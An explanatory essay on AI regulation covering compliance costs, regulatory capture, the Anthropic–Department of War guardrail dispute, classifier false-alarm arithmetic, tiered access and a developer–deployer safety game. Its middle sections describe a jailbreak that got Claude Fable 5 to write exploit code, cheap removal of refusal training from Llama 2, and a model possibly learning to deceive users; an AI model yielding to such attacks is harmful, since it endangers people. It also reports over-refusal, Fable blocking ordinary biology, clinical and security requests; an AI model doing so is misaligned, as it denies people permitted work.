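Sacks's point about start-ups is partly arithmetic. A compliance programme that costs $2 million a year takes 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, and 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. The actual cost of AI rules is harder to estimate. Before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that an average "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to make compliant and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify its compliance. On a product worth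 €170,000, that is between 5% and 9%. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that a small firm might pay up to €400,000. Much of the difference comes from whether the firm already has a quality-management system or must build one. Both figures were forecasts, and neither concerned frontier models.

Economists have measured what happened after an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites initially used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market for those suppliers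 became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining market share. Some of the lost apps may have been abusing people's data, in which case the law was working. Even so, these results support Sacks's fear that a broad law can hurt small firms and help a giant.

The data protection law applies to almost any business that handles personal information, but a law on frontier models can be much narrower. California's 2025 law applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the start-up in the example would not face them. The evidence on costs therefore counts most against rules for every use of AI, where the case for public oversight was already weakest.

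The argument about China is harder to assess. A national law can bind a foreign company that sells in the country, but it has little effect on an open model that anybody can download. Hugging Face switched to such a model during the break-in because of an American model's guardrails, but no law had required those guardrails. Strict guardrails can send customers to a foreign rival whether the government or the developer sets them. A law makes this worse when it stops the developer from loosening a guardrail that has proved too strict.

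### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why regulators often serve the industries they supervise. A rule that keeps prices high may be worth millions of dollars to each firm and cost each customer only a few dollars. The firms therefore hire lawyers and lobbyists, while customers have little reason to. The regulator also relies on the firms for information, and some of its staff may hope to work for them later.

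The Civil Aeronautics Board is the classic American example. From 1938 it decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Anyone who wanted to start an airline had to show that the public needed it, and existing airlines could object. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines and granted none. It had no power over flights within a single state. In the mid-1970s, flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost less than half as much as flying the slightly longer route from Boston to Washington.

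A board that licensed AI models could be captured in the same way. The largest developers would have the staff to help write its tests, and tests modelled on their methods might keep out a rival with a different and perhaps safer approach. But a company that writes its own rules already controls them without having to capture a regulator.

Alfred Kahn, an economist who became the board's chairman in 1977, helped persuade Congress to deregulate the airlines the following year, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Congress left the safety rules in place under a separate agency. The damage had come from the board's control over prices and market entry. An AI regulator that could only inspect companies and demand incident reports would control neither. Prior approval does control entry, so it needs stronger protection against capture.

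### The Department of War and Anthropic

Officials can also abuse their power over an industry for reasons other than helping it. In 2026 Anthropic accused the US government of doing this in a dispute over guardrails the company had set. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wanted them removed.

The department had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions by technical means. It could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down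 a model the department had installed.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it.

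Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Congress had created the power to make such designations so that the military could shut out suppliers who might plant faults or hidden access in its systems. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

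In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had acted illegally. The 2010 law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, and she found no reason to think that Anthropic would. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum. The government had claimed that Anthropic might have a back door into installed models, but its lawyers later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials had also kept negotiating, and the day after the designation the memorandum's author emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from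 all dealings with Anthropic.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 law it applied covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the manipulator's motives do not matter. Anthropic had no switch for turning Claude off, but this did not help its case, because the department would need newer versions and Anthropic shapes each version in training. Katsas also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

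Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" in this law meant deceptive and subversive acts, and that a supplier who openly enforces its terms commits none. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her worry seems justified. Every developer shapes its models in training, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any developer that insisted on a limit the department disliked. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Neomi Rao, one of the judges in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that applies equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors.

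The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

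### Who sets the limits when the state is the customer

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief for the government, would give the decision to elected leaders and the officials who answer to them. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they have no such power over Amodei. AFPI argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The government's best evidence for this view is Emil Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum, says Anthropic's leaders said that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that.

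The opposing argument starts from a seller's right to decide what it will sell. Anthropic knew from its own testing how Claude could fail, and a manufacturer that thinks its product is unsafe for some purpose has good reason not to supply it for that purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth himself said he had many to choose from, so the "veto" covered only Anthropic's product. Lin also accepted that the department could choose any supplier. On this view, if the government dislikes a contract, its remedy is to end it.

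The two limits also differ in who is best placed to set them. Whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous warfare is largely a technical question, so the developer's evidence deserves a lot of weight, but how much surveillance of Americans to permit is a political question. Amodei may well be right that the law is out of date, but knowing how a model works gives him no special authority to say what should replace it. Congress has a better claim to decide that than either Amodei or Hegseth. Until it does, "all lawful uses" leaves the matter to laws written before such surveillance was possible.

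No AI regulator was involved in the dispute, which opponents of oversight see as a warning about what officials do with power over guardrails. Hegseth used the government's power as a buyer, which it would keep even if the law left every guardrail to the developers. A narrow legal definition and a judge who could demand evidence restrained him in California, but the looser wording of the 2018 law let him prevail in Washington. The danger of abuse is therefore a strong reason to define public powers tightly and to make officials justify their decisions in court.

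It also counts against any prior-approval system that leaves the decision to an official's discretion, because a government that can hold up a release can ask for something in return. Even the voluntary arrangements of 2026 gave officials some of that leverage. Axios reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had received government "nods" before their wide release, though the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

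## Why uses differ so widely, and what a rule can attach to

Anthropic and the Department of War fell out over two uses of Claude. Claude has thousands of others, and a limit that suits one may be useless or harmful for another. A legislator who wants rules for AI models therefore still has to decide what the rules should apply to.

### What people do with the models

Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with Claude into more than 30 categories by what the user took away. The largest category, explanations, made up only 17% of conversations. Documents and reports made up 15%, and guidance 11%. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost half at weekends. Requests for recipes peaked at about 6 p.m., and requests for sleep advice at about 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

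Anthropic has also counted more than 3,000 work tasks in conversations with Claude. The ten most common made up 24% of the conversations in its sample. By February 2026 their share had fallen to 19%, The Decoder reports, so use was becoming more varied.

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so even a use limited to one user in a hundred involves more than ten million people. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a study of over a million conversations. Users wanted information or advice in 49% of messages, wanted ChatGPT to perform a task in 40%, and were expressing themselves in the other 11%. About one message in ten involved tutoring.

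One person can use the same app in very different ways. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares conversations in which people treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. When people used it as an assistant, they mostly gave it chores such as drafting emails and translating. When they used it as an adviser, they asked about health (21%) and finance (16%). When they used it as a companion, 43% of conversations were role-play and 24% concerned mental health. A user can turn the assistant into a companion without changing any settings, so a regulator cannot easily tell where one use ends and another begins.

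### The same answer in different settings

Knowing a painkiller's maximum safe dose is useful for the parent of a feverish child and dangerous for a suicidal teenager. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone developing a drug and someone planning a poisoning might ask about that venom in the same words.

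The developer sees the words and often little else, whereas a hospital knows its staff and a school knows how old its pupils are.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the kinds of harm differ too. Software for hiring, credit scoring or screening tenants helps someone make a decision about a person, so one set of rules about fairness and explanation can cover all three. A general-purpose model can do those jobs, but it can also write children's stories that are unsuitable for children, legal documents that contain invented facts, and code with security holes. A rule that covers the model in all these roles has to ignore most of what makes each one risky, and Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

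A general-purpose model is also harder to test, because it has no single task. The maker of a credit-scoring system can hold back some past loans, let the system predict which borrowers repaid, and count the errors. Testers of a general-purpose model instead use sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and these questions are often unlike real work. A deployer may then change the model's behaviour by giving it instructions or training it further. A hospital can therefore learn only a limited amount from the developer's tests about how well the model will handle its own patients' notes.

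### The arithmetic of false alarms

A developer that cannot see the setting in which a question is asked has to guess the user's intent from the words. When attackers are rare, even a very accurate classifier can block many more honest questions than malicious ones. Suppose users ask 1,000,000 questions about computer security and 0.1% of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the 1,000 malicious questions and wrongly blocks 5% of the 999,000 honest ones would block 990 malicious questions and 49,950 honest ones, or about 50 honest questions for every malicious one. If 10% of the questions were malicious, the same classifier would block 99,000 malicious questions and 45,000 honest ones.

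Whether it is worth blocking 50 honest users to stop one attacker depends on the harm the attacker would have done. If each wrongly blocked question wastes $2 of someone's time, the classifier costs honest users $99,900, or about $101 for each malicious question it stops. That is very cheap if the attacker would have shut down a hospital's computers, but the money is wasted if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere.

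The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5 seems to have been closer to the second case. In one instance, they got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, since the government had just restricted Fable. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

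An attacker can also reword a blocked request and try again. If each version had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 versions would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but persistence helps, so developers also look for suspicious patterns across many requests, which requires records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. After complaints, it designed a system in which business customers store the data in their own cloud accounts and, by default, do any human review themselves.

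Fable's guardrails triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but they heavily affected a few professions. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. It judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Security staff were heavily affected too. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads a team of offensive security researchers at IBM, complaining that Fable refused even to read blog posts with some connection to cybersecurity.

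Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. In September, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that cybersecurity interventions per coding session had fallen by about 60%. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. In the example, a 60% cut in false alarms would still leave 19,980 honest users blocked, about 20 for each attacker.

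### Looser guardrails for vetted customers

The usual response is to find out who is asking. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different guardrails. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser limits and is only for customers Anthropic has vetted. For example, a company that wants to test its defences by trying to break into its own systems needs Mythos, because Fable 5.1 passes such requests to a weaker model.

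Suppose vetted customers ask 80% of the honest questions in the example, and the developer switches the classifier off for them. The classifier then blocks 9,990 honest questions instead of 49,950. If no attacker passes the vetting, it still stops 990 of the 1,000 malicious questions. But if 20 of the malicious questions come from vetted accounts, perhaps stolen ones, all 20 get through, along with about 10 that the classifier misses, which is three times as many as before. Tiered access therefore works only as well as the vetting, and it gives attackers a reason to steal vetted accounts.

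It also gives the developer power over who may do certain kinds of work. Anthropic runs one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and worked with the US government to set up access for biologists. At release, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through either programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A small laboratory without contacts or a long record may find it harder to qualify than a large drug company. Governments already license pharmacists and some laboratories, so they could reasonably help decide who qualifies. This would also save each developer from checking the same people.

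### Use, model or company

Legislators also have to write rules before they know the setting. They can attach a rule to a use, such as deciding who gets a loan; to a model, such as any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power; or to a company, such as any firm that spends more than a certain sum on AI research.

Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules about uses and their consequences. Since the 1970s, for example, US law has required lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. The duty is the same whether a clerk, a formula or Claude assessed the application, so legislators do not have to rewrite it when the technology changes. Banking regulators also know much more about lending than an AI regulator would.

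Rules about uses miss dangers that arise before anyone uses the product, as in the Hugging Face break-in. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that a model may learn during training to deceive people. Its users could not detect or correct this, and might be the ones deceived.

Such rules can also cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems could materially affect access to jobs, loans or other services. They think it could have covered a firm that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, or even one that used a chatbot to draft the job description. Texas legislators replaced the bill with a much narrower one. Better drafting can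 solve much of this problem, for instance by limiting a rule to the final decision about an applicant.

A rule about models makes most sense when a dangerous ability could cause a catastrophe whatever product contains it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon will ignore a rule about permitted uses, and punishment after an epidemic comes too late. Wang and colleagues would accept technical triggers such as training compute under three conditions:

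1. A rule about uses is demonstrably impractical.
2. The harm is severe and plausible, and comes from the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh the damage it does.

DeepSeek-V3 illustrated why training compute is a poor trigger for regulation, and OpenAI's o1-mini is another example. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed a bill for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain that it would have fallen below the bill's threshold. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold.

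A legislator might instead name the dangerous abilities, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them. Companies also redesign products to escape technical definitions. Wang and colleagues give the example of European rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA, which led seed producers to use chemicals and radiation. These methods cause random mutations and may be just as risky.

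Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, written before Ball joined the White House science office, would regulate the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. They compare frontier developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make its products risky overnight, whereas a medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A developer can endanger people by letting a spy steal a powerful algorithm, failing to vet its staff or running an internal test carelessly. A rule about the whole company can cover all of these, and officials don't have to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

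The obvious way to evade the spending threshold would be to split the spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that there are few frontier developers to watch. They are more worried about dangerous models from companies below the threshold.

### A companion chatbot used by minors

Character.AI offers conversations with invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to one of them, and his mother sued the company that October. New York and California then passed laws on AI companions. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexual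 content. By default, it must remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

A rule about use fits this harm well, because the danger comes from the relationship and the operator can see the conversations. But a rule that covered only companion apps would miss most of the AI that people use as companions. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), 467 American and British adults who used AI socially were asked which AI was their companion. About 75% named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 20% named a dedicated app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI, mostly general-purpose, for company or emotional support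 in the past year. Dedicated apps still have many users. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20% of the sample had tried an AI companion on a platform such as Replika or Character.AI, though nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice.

Teenagers may differ from the adults in these surveys, but a similar case soon arose with a general-purpose chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, sued OpenAI over his suicide. California's definition may be broad enough to cover such a case, since it includes systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service.

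The duties towards minors depend on the operator knowing the user's age, which gives operators a reason not to find out. Mandatory age checks would remove the excuse of not knowing, but every adult would then have to prove their age or risk software mistaking them for a child.

A compute threshold would do little here, because a model far behind the frontier can be an engaging companion. A rule about models could target the behaviour instead. The British study also analysed 100 frontier models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour towards users increased over that period. Developers could reduce this behaviour in every product at once, if regulators could agree on how to measure it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company rule would cover OpenAI but miss Character.AI. Investors valued Character.AI at about $1 billion in 2023, so its annual research spending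 was almost certainly below that amount.

### A hospital's note-summarising tool

Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes, and a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. The hospital can check for such errors much better than the developer can, because it has the original notes and its doctors know which omissions are dangerous. Once the hospital has defined the task, it can test the tool almost as a bank tests credit-scoring software, by comparing a sample of the tool's summaries with ones that doctors have written. Medical privacy law already protects the notes.

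A rule about use is therefore the best of the three here, though existing health law may leave a gap. US law exempts some software that supports doctors from medical device rules if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A doctor could in principle reread the whole record, but hospitals buy summary tools so that doctors don't have to. A regulator could close the gap by requiring hospitals to test the summaries regularly.

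Rules about the model would add little protection against a missed allergy, and wide guardrails can interfere with ordinary clinical work. Before Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August 2026, Fable routed some ordinary clinical requests to a weaker model. A rule about the company could help with changes that the hospital cannot control. The developer might release an update that makes the summaries worse, or withdraw the model, as happened with Fable in June. The law could require developers to warn customers before a planned change. However, a hospital that relies on the developer's checks may do fewer of its own.

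### A model that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks. Users can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 models in 2023 for less than $200. Tiered access is impossible because everyone who downloads the weights gets the same model. The developer also cannot recall the copies.

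Open weights also have large benefits. The hospital could run the model on its own machines, so patients' notes would never leave the building and no developer could withdraw the tool. Hugging Face used an open model to fight off its intruder. A rule about use still works for the hospital, because regulators can find it and revoke its licence, but the rule will not stop a criminal who runs the same model in secret.

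A rule about models has to take effect before publication, because afterwards nobody controls all the copies. This is a strong reason to test the most capable open models before release, with the refusal training removed, since attackers will remove it. But such a rule would not bind foreign developers, and a compute threshold would miss efficient models. A rule about large companies would also miss smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to dangerous models behind the frontier. They write that strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail anyway without close cooperation between countries.

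They would instead spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend looking at everything an attacker needs besides AI. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory equipment. Since 2010 the US government has advised companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which they can do whichever model the customer used. Hackers need little more than a computer, so the best protection against them is to repair vulnerable software before they can exploit it.

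## Whether duties should fall on the model's maker or on the firm that builds the product

A hospital that wants software to summarise its patient notes will probably buy it from a company that has adapted a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A legislator who wants to prevent summaries from leaving out a patient's allergies has to decide which of these companies must prevent it.

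When a software company uses another firm's model to build a tool that writes summaries for doctors, the software company is the obvious choice to bear the duties. It knows that doctors will rely on the summaries, and it has the last chance to catch an error before the tool goes on sale. A rule for the model's developer would also have to cover thousands of other uses, so it could require little that is specific to medicine.

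The company that develops a model and the software company that builds a clinical tool on it do different safety work, as Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell, explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* The developer trains the model, tests it in general and builds its safeguards. The software company checks how the tool performs in a clinic, arranges for people to review its output and monitors its errors, but it cannot easily find weaknesses that came with the model. Laufer compares a rule that places duties only on the software company to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on large suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks, knowing that restaurants have to inspect whatever arrives.

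### A game between two firms

Laufer worked out when this would happen with two other computer scientists, Jon Kleinberg of Cornell and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, treat the making of an AI product as a game between one developer and one deployer. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026. In its simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the game has four steps:

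1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer, both or neither.
2. The firms agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer raises the model's safety to a level *x*, or withdraws.
4. The deployer raises the safety of the finished product to a level *y* and sells it, or withdraws.

If either firm withdraws, both get nothing. Otherwise the product earns *r* × *y*, so a safer product brings in more money. The developer gets a share *s* of this revenue and the deployer gets the rest. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. Their profits are:

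- Developer: *s·r·y* − *c₀·x*²
- Deployer: (1 − *s*)*·r·y* − *c₁·*(*y* − *x*)²

The numbers *c₀* and *c₁* represent how expensive safety work is for each firm.

Laufer and his coauthors solve the game by backward induction, working out the last move first. The deployer takes the developer's work as given and adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earned. With no minimum, it stops after adding (1 − *s*)*r*/2*c₁*. The developer can predict this, so it knows each unit of safety it adds will make the finished product one unit safer. The developer stops at *x* = *sr*/2*c₀*.

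If there is a minimum, a deployer that would have stopped below it must either meet the minimum or, if that would lose money, withdraw. The developer can predict this too.

The study has two main results, and both hold for any split that gives each firm some of the revenue:

- There is always some minimum that makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule at all. It applies only to the deployer, and it is lower than the level of safety the product would have reached anyway.
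- There is always some pair of minimums, one for each firm and slightly above what each would have reached anyway, that makes the product safer and both firms more profitable.

### A rule that backfires

Suppose *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. The regulator then bars the deployer from selling any product with safety below 0.40. The product already exceeds that minimum, so the rule looks harmless.

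But the developer can now do nothing and still count on a product with a safety of 0.40. The deployer would have to do all the work, but it would not withdraw, because it would still make a small profit of 0.04. If the developer made its usual contribution of 0.25, safety would rise only from 0.40 to 0.50. That would earn the developer an extra 0.05 but cost it 0.0625, so it contributes nothing. The product is less safe than before because the deployer has added only 0.15 of effort while the developer has cut 0.25.

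The formulas give these results for five possible rules:

| Minimum | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 for the deployer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 for the deployer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
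| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The headline of Yildirim's (2026) Gizmodo report on the study, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is too broad. In this example, a minimum below 0.375 for the deployer changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting its effort. Only minimums between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety, by a quarter at most. The range is narrower if the developer gets less of the revenue. With a fifth of it, the developer would cut its effort only if the minimum were above 0.45.

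A strict rule for the deployer alone makes the product as safe as setting minimums for both firms. If the deployer's minimum is 1.00, the developer has to contribute 0.29, because otherwise the deployer would withdraw and the developer would earn nothing. But the developer takes all the profit and the deployer only breaks even, so few start-ups would want to build medical tools under such a rule. Part of the case for regulating both firms is therefore that it helps keep deployers in business.

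### Why the firms don't just agree

With minimums for both firms, each earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. They could try to get the same result by each promising to add 0.50. But once the developer had added 0.50, the deployer could earn 0.3125 by breaking its promise and adding only 0.25. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never agreed. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't make the extra effort. A law that binds both firms solves the problem, and Laufer and his coauthors suggest that this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

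A contract might solve it too. The only contract in the game is a revenue split, and Laufer and his coauthors accept that other kinds might work better. For example, a developer could make the deployer promise a certain level of safety and sue if it fell short. A court would have to measure the product's safety to enforce that promise, but a regulator would also have to measure it.

### What the result depends on

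The study is theoretical and, as Laufer writes, does not measure the effect of any existing law. Its relevance therefore depends on how closely real companies resemble the two companies in its game.

The result still holds under some changes to the game. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule for the deployer backfires even when the firms can invest in performance as well as safety, provided that safety work doesn't make performance work so expensive that a firm would choose only one of them. They also let the firms renegotiate the split after hearing about the rule, and solved 49,686 games with different splits and minimums. Some rules backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried, but none of those rules applied to the developer alone.

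The game's assumption that either firm's safety work can replace the other's matters more, because a software company may be unable to repair a hidden flaw in a model at any price. If the regulator tested the finished product for that flaw, the software company would have to demand a better model, and the developer could not cut its effort. If the regulator tested only for things the software company could fix, the developer could neglect the flaw and nobody would make up for it.

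Customers in the game also pay for a safe product without caring who made it safe, whereas real developers can lose customers if they get a reputation for unsafe work. Suppose the developer earned an extra 0.1 for each unit of safety it added itself. With no rule, the product's safety would then be 0.55. A minimum of 0.40 would no longer tempt the developer to cut its effort, but a minimum of 0.45 still would. Concern for reputation therefore makes the product safer when there is no rule, but it doesn't remove the developer's incentive to rely on the deployer.

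A developer with many customers has less to gain from cutting its effort for one of them. Suppose it sells the same model to ten identical deployers and the regulator sets a weak minimum for one. Under the same formulas, the developer cuts its effort by a tenth, rather than to nothing, because its revenue from the other nine still depends on its work. However, all ten products use the same model, so the nine unregulated ones also become less safe, and a weak rule for medical tools could in theory make a tutoring app slightly worse.

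Laufer and his coauthors leave competition to future research. It would probably help, since a deployer whose profit had fallen from 0.1875 to 0.04 would have a strong reason to look for another developer. Liability would also help if courts made developers pay for harm caused by flaws in their models. In the game, harm reduces the developer's profit only if it reduces sales, so injuries to people who aren't customers may not affect that profit at all. Even the safety level of 0.50 that the firms reach without a rule may therefore be much too low.

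It is hard to know whether real rules would fall in the range where they backfire, because nobody can measure the safety of an AI product on a single scale. A legislature that wrote current good practice into law could easily land in that range, since the legal minimum would be close to what companies already do.

### Who decides what happens inside the deployer's business

A deployer can share the safety work with the developer and still insist on deciding what the model does in its own organisation. For example, whether a bank's AI agent should send a customer's file to an outside contractor depends on the bank's contract with the contractor, the applicable privacy rules and whether the right manager has agreed. The developer knows none of this, and the bank will suffer most of the consequences if the transfer goes wrong. Wang calls a developer's control over such decisions "authority without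 consequence".

Wang recommends a method called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. Before an important action, the bank checks that its policies allow the action, records the assumptions behind it and obtains any required approval, and afterwards it records the result. The bank keeps these records itself, separately from those of its AI suppliers, so an auditor can follow the decision even if the bank has since switched to another model.

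Wang finds that guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the government of Singapore puts much of the responsibility on the organisation that uses the AI, known as the deployer. The EU puts more on developers but still lets deployers organise their own human oversight. The American framework is voluntary, and none of these documents is evidence that giving deployers the final say makes AI safer.

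Wang's argument works well for the bank, which would bear the consequences of its own mistake, but less well when the consequences fall on somebody else. An employer that unfairly rejects an applicant may never learn that it did so, and government surveillance hurts the people being watched more than the officials who order it. Wang would still let developers set limits on the most dangerous abilities, since developers can often see those abilities first.

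Giving deployers the final say could also encourage the behaviour Laufer describes. If the bank approved every action, the developer might argue that the bank should have caught any mistake, even one caused by a flaw in the model. A law could avoid this by giving the bank authority over the transfer while requiring the developer to test whether its model follows instructions about confidential files.

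### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act gives duties to every firm in the chain. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that legislators should divide such duties according to how much control each firm has, what harm it can foresee, how much it benefits and how capable it is of taking precautions. For software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as "high-risk", the division is roughly this:

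| Firm | The Act's name for it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model and inform the firms that build on it; for models with "systemic risk", also assess and reduce that risk |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Manage risks, show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and design it so that people can oversee it |
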